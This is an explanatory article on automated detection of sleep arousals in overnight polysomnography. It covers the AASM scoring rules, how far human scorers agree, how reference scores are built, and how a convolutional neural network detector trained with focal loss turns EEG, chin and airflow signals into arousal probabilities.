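# Automated Detection of Sleep Arousals in Clinical Polysomnography: Accuracy, Safety and Oversight

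## Sleep arousals and how a sleep study is scored

A sleep arousal is a short episode of wake-like brain activity during sleep. Most last between 3 and 15 seconds, and the sleeper usually does not wake fully. Healthy people have them every night, but frequent arousals break up sleep and can leave people sleepy the next day, so sleep clinics count them.

The count comes from polysomnography (PSG), an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements, muscle tone, breathing, oxygen, heartbeat and leg movements. Doctors order it for suspected sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, and for narcolepsy, night-time epilepsy and some sleep movement disorders. A trained scorer then reviews the whole recording on a screen and marks the sleep stages, arousals, breathing events and leg movements. Software can now do much of this marking.

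### The overnight recording

In a laboratory study the technologist attaches the sensors in the evening, then asks the patient to move their eyes, jaw and feet and to change their breathing, and watches whether the right traces respond. The patient goes to sleep in a dark, quiet room while the technologist keeps an eye on the signals and a video feed. StatPearls, an online medical reference, puts the minimum for a valid study at two hours of sleep and gives this standard set of sensors:

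| Sensor | Signal | What a scorer reads from it |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes on the front, centre and back of the scalp | Electroencephalogram (EEG) | Sleep or wakefulness, sleep stage, arousals |
| Electrodes beside the eyes | Electrooculogram (EOG) | Slow rolling movements at sleep onset, rapid ones in REM sleep |
| Electrodes under the chin | Chin electromyogram (EMG) | Muscle tone, which drops in REM sleep |
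| Electrodes on the shins | Leg EMG | Periodic leg movements |
| Pressure sensor at the nostrils | Nasal pressure | Partial loss of airflow |
| Heat sensor at the nose and mouth | Thermal airflow | Complete or nearly complete loss of airflow |
| Belts around the chest and abdomen | Breathing effort | Whether the patient is still trying to breathe |
| Pulse oximeter | Blood oxygen | Falls in oxygen after breathing events |
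| Electrocardiogram (ECG) electrodes | Heartbeat | Heart rate and rhythm |
| Microphone and camera | Sound and video | Snoring, body position, unusual behaviour |

### Epochs and stages

Scorers divide the night into 30-second epochs, a unit left over from paper recorders, and generally give each epoch the stage that fills most of it. Seven hours of sleep make 840 epochs. The five stages are wake (W), three depths of non-REM sleep (N1, N2 and N3), and rapid-eye-movement, or REM, sleep (R).

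Scorers identify sleep stages mainly by the frequency of the EEG, measured in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). Delta waves run below 4 Hz, theta from 4 to just under 8, alpha from 8 to 13, and beta above that. Most people who lie awake with their eyes closed show alpha, strongest at the back of the head. In N1, low-amplitude theta waves replace alpha and the eyes roll slowly. N2 has two distinctive waveforms: sleep spindles, which are bursts at 11 to 16 Hz lasting at least half a second, and K-complexes, which are single large waves that swing sharply one way and then the other. In N3, the deepest stage, tall slow waves fill more than a fifth of the epoch. REM sleep combines a low-amplitude, mixed-frequency EEG with darting eyes and relaxed chin muscles. According to *Sleep Stage Scoring*, this scheme dates from 2007, when the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) replaced the 1968 rules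 of Rechtschaffen and Kales and merged their two deepest stages into N3.

An arousal of 5 or 10 seconds does not show up when sleep is staged in 30-second epochs, because sleep still fills most of the epoch. In tests of the staging program *AnySleep*, the program labeled only 7.7% of expert-marked arousal time as wake when it worked in 30-second epochs, but 57.7% when it worked in steps of about 2 seconds. Scorers therefore mark arousals separately, as events with their own start and end.

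An experienced technologist often takes 1.5 to 2 hours to score one sleep study by hand, according to *Emerging challenges in the transition from manual to automated sleep scoring* (Penzel and Salanitro, 2025).

### The arousal rule

Most sleep laboratories follow the AASM manual. Pitkänen, Nikkonen and colleagues, in *Multi-centre arousal scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution*, a 2023 study in which ten scorers marked the same 50 recordings, quote its current rule. A scorer marks an arousal in N1, N2, N3 or R under these conditions:

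- The EEG shifts abruptly in frequency, and the new activity includes theta, alpha or frequencies above 16 Hz, but not spindles.
- The shift lasts at least 3 seconds.
- At least 10 seconds of stable sleep came before it.
- In REM sleep, the chin EMG also rises for at least 1 second during the shift.

The rule has to exclude spindles by name because their frequencies overlap the top of the alpha band. The chin condition helps in REM sleep, where a shift towards theta or alpha is hard to tell from the background but a rise in muscle tone stands out. Both rhythms are part of normal REM sleep, as Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers in unseen data*. A 1999 comparison of five sets of criteria found that two scorers agreed least when bursts shorter than the 3-second minimum also counted.

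*The scoring of arousal in sleep* (Bonnet, Doghramji and colleagues, 2007) describes how the rapid growth of sleep medicine in the 1980s drew new attention to events that researchers had been seeing for years. The American Sleep Disorders Association, now the AASM, published the first standard rules in *EEG arousals* (1992), before the manual. The AASM kept the core of that definition in the manual, but some details have differed between laboratories and over time. The National Sleep Research Resource's *Cleveland Family Study EEG arousal*, a scoring guide for a research project that used the 1992 criteria, includes delta waves among the qualifying frequencies and allows a rise in chin muscle activity of just over half a second. An arousal scored in an older research dataset therefore does not always meet the present rule, which matters when developers train software on such data.

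Version 3 of the manual, from February 2023, was still the latest edition AASM listed in July 2026. AASM-accredited laboratories had to adopt it by the end of 2023. AASM's *Summary of Updates in Version 3* (2023) lists one new arousal rule, on arousals that come immediately before a change to wake. A note in version 2.6 stated that such an arousal "may still be scored". Under version 3, scorers must score it, so a person who stirs and then wakes up gets both an arousal and a wake epoch. The rule applies to children as well as adults, since AASM's *Scoring of Sleep and Associated Events FAQs* set no age limit for arousal scoring.

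### One arousal, second by second

Suppose a patient has been in N2 for several minutes and a new epoch begins. The more detailed conventions below come from the Cleveland guide, and other laboratories may use different ones.

From second 0 to second 12, the EEG shows low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity, with a spindle at second 4. The nasal pressure trace has been shrinking since the previous epoch, but the belts show that the chest and abdomen are still moving. This stretch meets the rule that at least 10 seconds of stable sleep must precede an arousal.

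At second 12, a K-complex appears. It does not count towards the length of the arousal because the frequency has not changed yet. A slow wave at this point is typical. *Cortical activity upon awakening from sleep reveals consistent spatio-temporal gradients across sleep stages in human EEG* reports that slow activity peaked before fast activity in the spontaneous non-REM arousals of 15 people.

At second 13, the trace turns fast and dense, with alpha and some activity above 16 Hz. The scorer checks that both central EEG channels show this change. A change in only one of two good channels is probably an artefact, a disturbance that does not come from the brain. The scorer marks the start of the arousal at second 13.

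From second 14 to second 16, the chin trace thickens, the heart speeds up and the breaths on the nasal trace return to full size. Muscle activity can leak into the EEG and look like fast brain waves, so the scorer looks for a change in the underlying EEG rhythm. If the onset is unclear, zooming out to a 60-second view often helps. At second 16 the shift has lasted 3 seconds and qualifies as an arousal.

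At second 20, the slower background returns and the scorer marks the end of the arousal. It lasted 7 seconds, close to the average of 8.4 seconds that Pitkänen and colleagues measured across their ten scorers.

At second 26, alpha returns for 4 seconds. The scorer does not mark it as an arousal because only 6 seconds of sleep have passed since the last one.

The epoch is still scored as N2 because sleep fills most of it. If the arousal had lasted more than 15 seconds and contained waking EEG, the epoch would have been scored as wake. Under the AASM staging rules, an arousal that interrupts N2 or REM sleep can also cause the sleep after it to be scored as N1.

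In REM sleep, the same EEG shift would have counted as an arousal only with the thicker chin trace. Under the Cleveland guide, the rise in chin tone can come anywhere within the arousal, even at its end, but if chin tone has already been fluctuating, the rise must be larger than those fluctuations. Much of this depends on the scorer's visual judgment, and trained scorers often disagree.

### What triggers arousals, and what they do

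In the ten-scorer study, scorers labelled about 38% of all marked arousals as related to breathing, 29% as related to limb movement and 32% as "spontaneous", meaning the recording showed no trigger. A few were associated with teeth grinding. The participants were 50 people in Iceland who slept at home, most at raised risk of sleep apnea, insomnia or restless legs, so the proportions in a clinic will differ.

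These labels are based on timing, which does not prove cause. By default, the scoring software linked an arousal to a breathing event if less than 5 seconds separated them. For periodic leg movements, the AASM rule accepts any overlap or a gap of under half a second, regardless of which came first. An arousal can therefore get a leg-movement label even if the leg moved just after the arousal began. Noise is another known trigger, and *Validation of an Automatic Arousal Detection Algorithm for Whole-Night Sleep EEG Recordings* notes that arousals become more frequent in noisy surroundings. None of the labels in the ten-scorer study covers noise, so an arousal caused by a slammed door would most likely have been labeled spontaneous.

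Healthy sleep includes some arousals, which researchers think keep sleep reversible, so that a sleeper can still respond to the world. *EEG arousal norms by age* (2007) reports on 76 healthy adults aged 18 to 70, none of whom had sleep apnea or periodic leg movements. All age groups had arousals, but the rate was lowest in people up to 30, higher in those aged 31 to 50, and highest in those over 50. Men and women had similar rates. An arousal rate that is normal at age 65 may therefore need closer review at age 25.

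Some of the evidence that frequent arousals do harm comes from experiments. Bonnet and colleagues reviewed studies in which researchers provoked arousals, and the sleepers developed deficits similar to those after total sleep deprivation. Arousals also raise blood pressure and heart rate, and *Classification and automatic scoring of arousal intensity during sleep stages using machine learning* links the broken sleep to a decline in cognitive function. The effect of arousals is harder to isolate in patients, because someone with sleep apnea has falling oxygen as well as arousals, and either could contribute to the symptoms.

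### The numbers on the report

The arousal index (ArI) is the number of arousals divided by the hours of sleep. A patient with 140 arousals in 7 hours of sleep has an index of 20. Because the divisor is sleep time, a mistake in sleep staging can change the index even when every arousal is scored correctly. The index also counts a faint 3-second arousal the same as a strong 14-second one.

The main measure of disturbed breathing is the apnea-hypopnea index (AHI), the number of apneas and hypopneas per hour of sleep. An apnea is a fall in airflow of at least 90% for at least 10 seconds. It is obstructive if the belts show continuing effort to breathe, central if they show none, and mixed if effort returns partway through. A hypopnea is a smaller fall in airflow, of at least 30% for at least 10 seconds, together with either a fall in blood oxygen of at least 3 percentage points or an arousal.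 In adults, an AHI below 5 is normal, 5 to 14 means mild sleep apnea, 15 to 30 moderate and above 30 severe.

A second definition of hypopnea requires an oxygen fall of 4 points, regardless of arousals. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, uses this definition. The AASM used to class it as acceptable but downgraded it to optional in version 3. Under the 3% definition, a single arousal can determine whether a stretch of shallow breathing counts toward the AHI.

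Despite its name, a respiratory effort-related arousal (RERA) is a breathing event that ends in an arousal. For at least 10 seconds, the patient works harder to breathe or the top of each breath on the airflow trace flattens, but the event does not meet the definition of an apnea or hypopnea. Scorers mark the RERA on the breathing signals and the arousal itself on the EEG. Even experts mix up the two. After the ten-scorer study, Pitkänen and colleagues learned that some participants had marked RERAs on the EEG and others had not scored them at all, so they left RERAs out of their analysis.

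### Why laboratories want software

In a laboratory that records several patients a night, scoring each night's recordings takes more than a full working day. Penzel and Salanitro expect automation to free technologists to check signal quality and look after patients, and to make scores more consistent between centres. An algorithm with fixed settings also produces the same scores each time it is run on the same recording, whereas a tired person may score it differently the second time.

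Software can score consistently and still be wrong. It can miss arousals, which lowers the arousal index and can remove a hypopnea if the oxygen drop was too small for it to count without the arousal. It can also mark false arousals, for instance where muscle activity has leaked into the EEG, which raises the arousal index and can add hypopneas. Both kinds of error can occur in the same night and partly cancel out, so the total can look plausible even when many of the marks are wrong.

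The remaining danger is that a clinician sees nothing odd in the reported index and trusts it without opening the traces. Penzel and Salanitro warn against this and discuss a single-centre study in which two experienced scorers agreed well with each other but the software agreed unexpectedly poorly with them. Nobody could have seen this disagreement from the software's report alone, because checking requires the signals themselves. Version 3 of the manual recommends that scoring systems be able to display the raw data so that a person can review and edit the automated marks.

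## How far human scorers agree

A person checking automated marks has only the traces and the scoring rule to go by. The rule sets a minimum duration but gives no figure for how large or sudden the change in the EEG must be, so each scorer decides by eye what counts as abrupt. Falls in blood oxygen are easier to score because a pulse oximeter produces a number and a computer can count every drop of 3 percentage points. No sensor provides a comparable measurement for arousals, and *Validation of an Automatic Arousal Detection Algorithm for Whole-Night Sleep EEG Recordings* notes that there is no way to know which events are "true arousals".

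Developers rely on human marks both to train a detector and to test it. A detector trained on data from a scorer who marks few arousals will tend to mark few as well. It will then do well when tested against that scorer and badly against one who marks more.

### Kappa and the ICC

Raw agreement makes scorers look better than they are, because most of the night contains no arousals. Suppose two scorers each mark an arousal in 100 of 1,000 epochs, and 55 of those epochs are the same:

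| | Scorer B marks an arousal | Scorer B marks none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A marks an arousal | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Scorer A marks none | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 55 + 855 = 910 epochs, or 91%. But two people who scattered 100 marks each at random would both mark about 1% of the epochs (10% of 10%) and both leave 81% empty (90% of 90%). They would agree on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

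kappa = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two scorers. Researchers label ranges of kappa with words such as "fair" and "moderate", but they use these words loosely. For example, Pitkänen and colleagues use both for a kappa of 0.40.

Many studies compare scorings second by second, which raises chance agreement further. In the ten-scorer study, arousals filled between 1.1% and 4.2% of recording time, depending on the scorer. Two people who each marked 3% of seconds at random would agree on 94% of all seconds. A second-by-second kappa also falls when scorers mark the same arousal but start or end it at different moments.

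The intraclass correlation (ICC) works on one number per patient, such as the arousal index. In its usual form for absolute agreement, it is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between patients:

ICC = patient variance / (patient variance + scoring variance)

If patients' arousal indexes have a standard deviation of 10 and scoring adds an error with a standard deviation of 5, the ICC is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80. If the same scorers assess patients whose indexes have a standard deviation of only 5, the ICC drops to 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.50, even though the scoring error is unchanged. The ICC also doesn't measure whether scorers marked the same events. Two scorers who both count 20 arousals per hour agree perfectly on that patient's index, even if they marked different events.

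### What happens when several people score the same sleep

In the simplest kind of test, experts judge whether a short piece of EEG shows an arousal. Drinnan, Murray and colleagues (1998), in *Interobserver variability in recognizing arousal in respiratory sleep disorders*, asked experts in 14 laboratories to judge 90 EEG events, nine from each of ten patients with suspected sleep apnea. The number of events each expert accepted as arousals ranged from 23 to 53, and kappa was 0.47. Because the researchers had picked the events beforehand, the result doesn't account for arousals that a scorer would overlook in a full night's recording.

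In *Agreement in the Scoring of Respiratory Events and Sleep* (Magalang, Chen and colleagues, 2013), an experienced technologist at each of nine centres across Asia, Australia, Europe and the Americas scored the same 15 full-night recordings using the centre's own software. The ICC was 0.68 for the arousal index and 0.95 for the AHI. The arousal figure is imprecise because there were only 15 recordings (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.85). The researchers concluded that joint projects may not need to send all their recordings to one place for scoring, but the arousal result supports this much less well than the AHI result does.

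The ten-scorer study was larger and found weaker agreement. Its scorers came from seven centres, used the same software and had instructions to set aside their local habits. Even so, one marked 2,737 arousals in the 50 recordings (an average arousal index of 7.6) and another marked 8,679 (an average of 25.1). The overall ICC was 0.41, with a range of 0.04 to 0.88 between pairs of scorers. The second-by-second Fleiss' kappa was 0.40.

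Pitkänen and colleagues also grouped overlapping marks into clusters, each representing one possible arousal. Of the 19,192 clusters, 59% were marked by only one or two scorers and 28% by five or more. Even the scorer who marked the most clusters marked fewer than half of them.

Part of the disagreement comes from the study's design. The scorers chose when the night began and ended, and some corrected automatic marks instead of starting from scratch, which also affects agreement. When the researchers kept only the time that all ten had scored, the ICC rose to 0.53 and kappa to 0.43. One scorer marked most arousals as 3 seconds long, the minimum. This scorer's total of 6,098 arousals was unremarkable, but kappa with the other nine scorers never exceeded 0.13. The researchers suggest that some scorers see no point in marking the exact length, since the arousal index only counts events. Without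 this scorer, the overall kappa was 0.45.

Scorers still disagree a lot after these corrections, and this result is not unusual. Two earlier whole-night studies by Ruehland and colleagues, which Pitkänen and colleagues review, found kappas of 0.42 with three scorers and 0.53 with four.

### Why one home study reports 0.62 and another 0.89

Some pairs of scorers agree much more closely. *Methods for home-based self-applied polysomnography* (Punjabi, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports on the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study, a long-running US study of men with and without HIV. The men put on the sensors at home, and one central facility scored the recordings. A second trained technician rescored 45 of them, and the ICC for the arousal index was 0.89. In *Feasibility and acceptance of self-applied home type-II PSG studies* (Uhles, Alisic and colleagues, 2025), patients also recorded themselves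 at home, using adhesive patches. Two scorers independently scored 41 recordings, and the ICC was 0.62.

The equipment does not explain the gap well, because both studies recorded EEG from the forehead and neither used a chin electrode. In the AIDS cohort, the missing chin signal may have lowered agreement in REM sleep, where the ICC was 0.68 compared with 0.90 in non-REM sleep, but overall agreement was still high.

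Shared training is a more plausible explanation. The technicians in the AIDS cohort followed one protocol in one facility, while the patch study paired a scoring company with a separate accredited scorer. In the ten-scorer study, all three pairs of colleagues from the same centre also had above-average kappas. *Reliability of scoring respiratory disturbance indices and sleep staging* (Whitney, Gottlieb and colleagues, 1998) reports that the Sleep Heart Health Study, a large US project on sleep apnea and heart disease, began with an arousal-index ICC of only 0.54. The figure rose to between 0.72 and 0.78 as the project went on. A common protocol was evidently not enough at the start, and practice together seems to have helped.

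The ICC also depends on how much patients differ from one another. In the patch study, the average arousal index was about 3.5, with a standard deviation of about 4. When patients differ so little, a disagreement of two or three arousals per hour greatly lowers the ICC. An index of 3.5 is surprisingly low for a group with an average AHI of around 16. Perhaps arousals were hard to see in these recordings, or both scorers marked very few of them.

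The reported ICCs may understate the gap between the two studies. Uhles and colleagues calculated theirs for the average of two scorers' values, which is always more reliable than one scorer's value. Their 0.62 corresponds to about 0.45 for a single scorer. Punjabi and colleagues do not specify which form they used, but if it was the same one, their 0.89 would still correspond to 0.80. Neither study can separate the effect of scorers' training from that of differences between patients, so it is safest to treat each figure as a description of those scorers with those recordings.

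### Where the disagreement lies

Scorers agree best where an arousal stands out from its background. In the ten-scorer study, kappa was 0.53 in N3, where fast activity interrupts tall slow waves, and 0.45 in both N1 and N2. Drinnan and colleagues found a wider gap, with a kappa of 0.60 in deep sleep and 0.28 in light sleep. In both studies, agreement in REM sleep fell between these values.

Agreement was lowest for arousals in epochs that most scorers had staged as wake (kappa 0.25), and three of the ten scorers marked far more of these than the rest. Version 3 of the manual, which came later, has a stricter rule on arousals just before waking. This could reduce the disagreement, though scorers would still have to decide whether the person was asleep beforehand.

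Scorers agreed much better on the number of arousals per hour for arousals related to breathing (ICC 0.65) than for spontaneous ones (0.23). Pitkänen and colleagues think that scorers look harder at the EEG around a possible hypopnea because the AHI can depend on what they find there. Scorers also rely on signals other than the EEG. In a study by Thomas that Pitkänen and colleagues review, two scorers sorted the EEG changes at the ends of breathing events into six categories. They agreed on 90.5% of the changes when they could see the breathing traces, and on 58.7% when they had the EEG alone.

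The evidence is less clear on whether scorers agree less about short events. Scorers in the 1999 comparison of criteria agreed least when very short bursts counted, but among the 90 events that Drinnan and colleagues used, agreement was unrelated to duration. Scorers seem to have difficulty near the 3-second limit, where a small difference in where they mark the start or end decides whether the event counts. In the ten-scorer study, scorers who marked the same arousal differed on average by 1.7 seconds on its start and 3.1 seconds on its end.

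The same ten people also scored sleep stages and breathing events in the same 50 recordings. Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023), in *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, report on the stages, and Pitkänen, Pitkänen and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events*, on the breathing:

| What they scored | Agreement on each patient's total (ICC) | Agreement on timing (Fleiss' kappa) |
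|---|---|---|
| Arousals | 0.41 (arousal index) | 0.40, second by second |
| Breathing events | 0.93 (AHI) | 0.32, second by second |
| Sleep stages | 0.96 (total sleep time) | 0.71, in 30-second epochs |

Staging is easier than arousal scoring, partly because it uses a longer time step. Agreement on staging is weakest for N1, with a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.86 for REM sleep. N1 is the stage next to wakefulness, so staging and arousal scoring are both difficult near the boundary between sleep and wakefulness. Nikkonen and colleagues also found that scorers agreed less on the sleep stages of people with higher arousal indexes.

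Scorers agreed on the AHI but hardly on the seconds that breathing events occupied, partly because the AHI does not depend on where an event starts and ends. The AHI also varied about twice as much between these 50 people as the arousal index did, which raises its ICC. Despite the AHI's ICC of 0.93, all ten scorers agreed on the apnea severity category of only 34% of the participants.

Results from the Sleep Heart Health Study suggest that the oximeter is a further reason. When Whitney and colleagues defined breathing events by airflow and effort alone, the ICC for events per hour was 0.74. Requiring an arousal as well, which adds a second human judgment, raised it only to 0.77. When they required a fall in oxygen, which the oximeter measures, the ICC was above 0.90.

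### Building a reference score

Anyone who tests a detector has to turn these conflicting marks into one reference score, and the choice affects the result.

The cheapest reference uses one scorer per recording. It gives a definite label for every second but doesn't show how many other scorers would have disagreed. A detector that found 15 arousals per hour would seem to mark twice as many as it should if the reference came from whichever of the ten scorers marked the fewest, and to miss a large share if it came from the one who marked the most.

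A majority score reduces the influence of any one scorer. Pitkänen and colleagues counted a second as arousal if at least five of their ten scorers had marked it. The resulting score contained 5,213 arousals, and eight of the ten scorers had each marked more than that. A second with four votes was treated the same as one with none. Individual scorers also match a majority score better than they match each other, partly because their own marks went into it.

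The number of scorers who must mark an arousal for it to count is a free choice. *Validation of an Automatic Arousal Detection Algorithm for Whole-Night Sleep EEG Recordings* had two scorings of each recording and used both an inclusive reference, containing every arousal marked in either scoring, and a conservative one, containing only those marked in both. If an algorithm detects an arousal that was marked in only one scoring, the detection is correct under the inclusive reference but a false alarm under the conservative one.

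An expert panel discusses the disputed events. The *SRC Manual of Operations and Scoring Rules* (2014) describes how this worked at the MESA Sleep Reading Center, which scored the sleep recordings of the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, a US study of heart disease. At least once a month, the scorers each scored the same 50 epochs and then discussed every difference to try to reach a consensus. If they could not, they labelled the event "indeterminate". Discussion can catch mistakes, such as an artefact that one scorer took for an arousal. But the final score does not show the disagreement, and a senior colleague's opinion may have settled it. A test that leaves out the indeterminate events is also easier than clinical work, where someone has to decide how to score them.

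Panels are too slow for thousands of recordings, so large studies calibrate their scorers and then let each work alone. At the MESA Sleep Reading Center, a new scorer had to score 50 recordings under supervision and, on ten standard recordings, reach 95% agreement with a senior scorer on the breathing index, 90% on sleep stages and 85% on the arousal index. The centre then tracked each scorer's averages, reviewed recordings if the averages differed by more than 15%, and retrained anyone who differed from the consensus three times in a row.

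Such a system produces consistent data, but it measures only how well scorers agree with the centre's own senior scorers. The requirement for arousals is looser because they are harder to score, and it compares totals, which can match even when scorers mark different events. Scorers can also learn habits particular to their centre. The median human-marked arousal lasted 9.1 seconds in the MESA recordings and 6.9 seconds in the ten-scorer study. One scorer's habit of marking 3-second arousals accounts for some of that difference, and differences between the patients may account for more. Software trained on either set of marks will learn the typical arousal length in that set.

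### Mistakes or ambiguous sleep?

If scorers disagree mostly because they make mistakes, better training should remove most of the disagreement, and the best scorers should set the reference score. But if the events themselves are ambiguous, training can only teach scorers to resolve the ambiguity in the same way.

Some of the disagreement is certainly error. Some scorers in the ten-scorer study probably forgot to delete automatic marks from before and after the night. The scorer who marked the fewest arousals marked about as many movement-related ones as the others but far fewer related to breathing, which looks like a personal habit. In the Sleep Heart Health Study, agreement improved even though the rules stayed the same.

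The EEG provides evidence that some events are ambiguous. Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers*, used the same 50 recordings to measure the strength of the brain waves during every event that any scorer had marked. In sleep, events marked by at least five scorers showed more theta, alpha and fast activity than events with fewer votes. In REM sleep, their median power above 16 Hz was roughly three times as high. Random slips would not explain why events with fewer votes showed a weaker version of the same pattern. However, the scoring rule requires a change in the EEG, and the researchers did not compare each event with the EEG just before it. Muscle activity may also have added to the fast frequencies. The pattern did not hold during wakefulness, when some of the strongest events had few votes.

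In *Validation of an Automatic Arousal Detection Algorithm for Whole-Night Sleep EEG Recordings*, scorers in Basel and a scorer in Liège separately marked arousals in the same 35 recordings. The Basel scorers marked more arousals, including most of those the Liège scorer marked. The two sides apparently recognised the same kind of event but differed in how strong it had to be before they marked it.

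Both views are therefore partly right, but ambiguity seems to explain more of the disagreement that remains among trained scorers. Arousals range from faint to obvious, and scorers must answer yes or no under a rule that doesn't define the dividing line. Training moves scorers towards a common line, which makes their scores reproducible. This is very useful when a clinic compares a patient's results before and after treatment, but another laboratory can train its staff just as well and settle on a different line. If a reference score records how many scorers marked each event, missing an arousal that all ten marked can count more against a detector than missing one that divided them.

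## How software computes arousal probabilities from the signals

Scorers decide yes or no for each possible arousal, but most current detectors first compute a number between 0 and 1 for every second or so of the night. A separate set of rules then turns these numbers into counted arousals. The detector that Pitkänen and colleagues published in July 2026, and tested on the 50 recordings from the ten-scorer study, is a good example because it uses only three signals, and its code and training recordings are publicly available.

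### Preparing the three signals

The first signal is the EEG from the right centre of the scalp, measured against an electrode behind the left ear. It shows the frequency shift that defines an arousal. The second is the chin EMG, which is required for scoring arousals in REM sleep. The third is nasal pressure, which helps identify arousals related to breathing.

A human scorer sees more signals than a detector with one EEG channel. The detector cannot check a change against a second channel, and if the electrode works loose, it has no other brain signal to use. It also does not use leg signals. The training recordings came from MESA, the US heart disease study, which recorded the movement of both legs with one combined sensor instead of separate muscle electrodes. Few other laboratories' leg signals would have matched it, so the researchers left the legs out, although they think leg signals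 could help with arousals linked to leg movements.

A program prepares the signals in three steps. It first filters them, keeping 0.3 to 32 Hz in the EEG and 10 to 32 Hz in the chin signal. Slow drift, for example from sweating, lies below these ranges, and mains hum lies above them.

Next, the program resamples the signals to 64 values per second. The original equipment stored 200 or 256 values per second for EEG. A signal with 64 values per second can only represent frequencies up to 32 Hz, so the filters remove faster activity, which would otherwise appear after resampling as false, slower waves. The chin signal loses the most, because much muscle activity is faster than 32 Hz. MESA stored nasal pressure at only 32 values per second, so the program fills in values between the recorded ones. This adds no information but gives all three signals the same time step.

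Finally, the program normalises each signal over the whole night by subtracting the night's mean from every value and dividing by the night's standard deviation. This puts all recordings on one scale, because EEG amplitude differs between people and between amplifiers for reasons unrelated to arousals. If the standard deviation is 15 microvolts, a peak 45 microvolts above the mean becomes 3. If long stretches of movement artefact doubled the standard deviation to 30, the same peak would become 1.5. A noisy hour can therefore reduce the normalised amplitude of arousals in the rest of the night. Normalising this way also requires the complete recording, so this version of the program could not run live at the bedside.

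After these steps, a seven-hour recording consists of about 4.8 million numbers (64 values per second in each of three signals, over 25,200 seconds). The detector turns them into 25,200 probabilities.

### From waveforms to a probability

The detector is a convolutional neural network. A convolution slides a short row of weights along the signal. At every position, it multiplies each weight by the signal value beneath it and adds up the results. If the weights rise and fall ten times per second, the sum is large wherever the EEG contains a 10 Hz alpha rhythm in step with them, and close to zero where the EEG is flat or slow. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

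The network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder alternates convolutions with steps that shorten the signal, so each later layer covers a longer stretch of the night in less detail. An early layer might respond to single waves, a middle layer to a burst of fast activity, and a deep layer to several minutes of steady N2 sleep. The decoder expands this compressed description to one result per second, using the detailed output of the matching encoder layers to restore the exact timing.

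This arrangement, called a U-Net, comes from image analysis, where it outlines objects pixel by pixel. It suits arousal detection because identifying an arousal depends on both the detail of the signal and its context. For example, a burst of alpha can be an arousal if the patient has been asleep for the past minute, but part of ordinary wakefulness if the patient has been awake.

Pitkänen and colleagues' network has two further parts. One calculates how much each of the network's internal channels should contribute for a given recording, so that a channel carrying mostly noise can count for less. The other runs several convolutions in parallel, each with a different gap between the signal values it uses. Wide gaps let a convolution cover a long stretch of signal with few weights.

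For every second, the last layer produces an arousal probability and a non-arousal probability, which add up to 1.

### Why the network learned sleep stages first

The researchers split the 2,052 usable MESA recordings into 1,642 for training the network, 205 for choosing the best version and 205 for testing.

The researchers first trained the network to stage sleep. They gave every second of each 30-second epoch the stage that a human had assigned to the whole epoch, and trained the network to reproduce these labels. They then replaced the last layer, which had one output for each of the five stages, with a new layer that had two outputs, and continued training on the arousal marks. The other layers started with their weights from staging, and training could still change all of them.

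In both rounds, the network trained on batches of eight recordings, using a two-hour segment from each that began at a random time. It made 100 passes through the training data. After each pass, the researchers measured its error on the 205 validation recordings, and they kept the version with the lowest error.

They do not explain why staging came first, but it gives the network far more examples to learn from, because every second of the night has a stage and only a few percent of seconds contain an arousal. Alpha, spindles and slow waves define the stages, and a detector must also recognise them to tell an arousal from its background. The rule for scoring an arousal also depends on the stage.

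The second round of training began with much smaller weight adjustments than the first, which fits this explanation, because small adjustments preserve more of what the network has already learned. But the researchers report no version that skipped the staging round, so it is unclear how much that round helped. The staging network was needed anyway to supply the hours of sleep for the arousal index.

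### Rare arousals and the focal loss

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For each second of the recording, it adds −ln(p) to the total, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The amount added is 0.11 if p is 0.9, and 2.30 if p is 0.1.

Cross-entropy works less well when one answer is much rarer than the other, a problem called class imbalance. Arousals fill only about 1% to 4% of the ten-scorer recordings and close to 6% of the MESA test recordings, which came from older people with more sleep apnea. A network that gave each second of a recording a low arousal probability would be right nearly all the time but find no arousals.

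Pitkänen and colleagues therefore used the focal loss, which comes from software that finds objects in images:

FL(p) = −α × (1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

The weight α is 0.75 for seconds that scorers marked as arousal and 0.25 for all others, so an arousal second counts three times as much. The factor (1 − p)^γ, with γ set to 2, shrinks the loss for seconds that the network already gets right. For a true arousal second, the results are:

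- With an arousal probability of 0.9: 0.75 × 0.1² × 0.105 = 0.0008
- With an arousal probability of 0.1: 0.75 × 0.9² × 2.303 = 1.4

The bad answer's loss is 22 times the good answer's under cross-entropy and about 1,770 times under the focal loss.

The difference is clearer over a whole night. Suppose arousals fill 3% of an eight-hour recording, and a lazy network gives every second an arousal probability of 0.1:

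| | Total cross-entropy | Total focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 864 arousal seconds, all missed | 1,989 | 1,209 |
| 27,936 other seconds, all correct | 2,943 | 7 |

Most of the cross-entropy comes from seconds that the network already classifies correctly. The network can reduce it considerably by lowering the arousal probability of those seconds from 0.1 towards 0, without detecting more arousals. Over 99% of the focal loss comes from missed arousals, so the network has to detect some of them to reduce this loss substantially.

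Because α makes each arousal second count three times as much as a non-arousal second, the network's output can't be read directly as the probability of an arousal. If scorers mark a certain kind of second as arousal one time in four, the weighting makes the arousal and non-arousal cases count equally, and the loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.5. If the network has learned well, an output of 0.5 therefore means a chance of about 25%. The detector chooses the class with the higher output, so it tends to mark too many arousals rather than too few. The output is still useful for ranking events, since in the ten-scorer recordings it rose steadily with the number of scorers who had marked an event.

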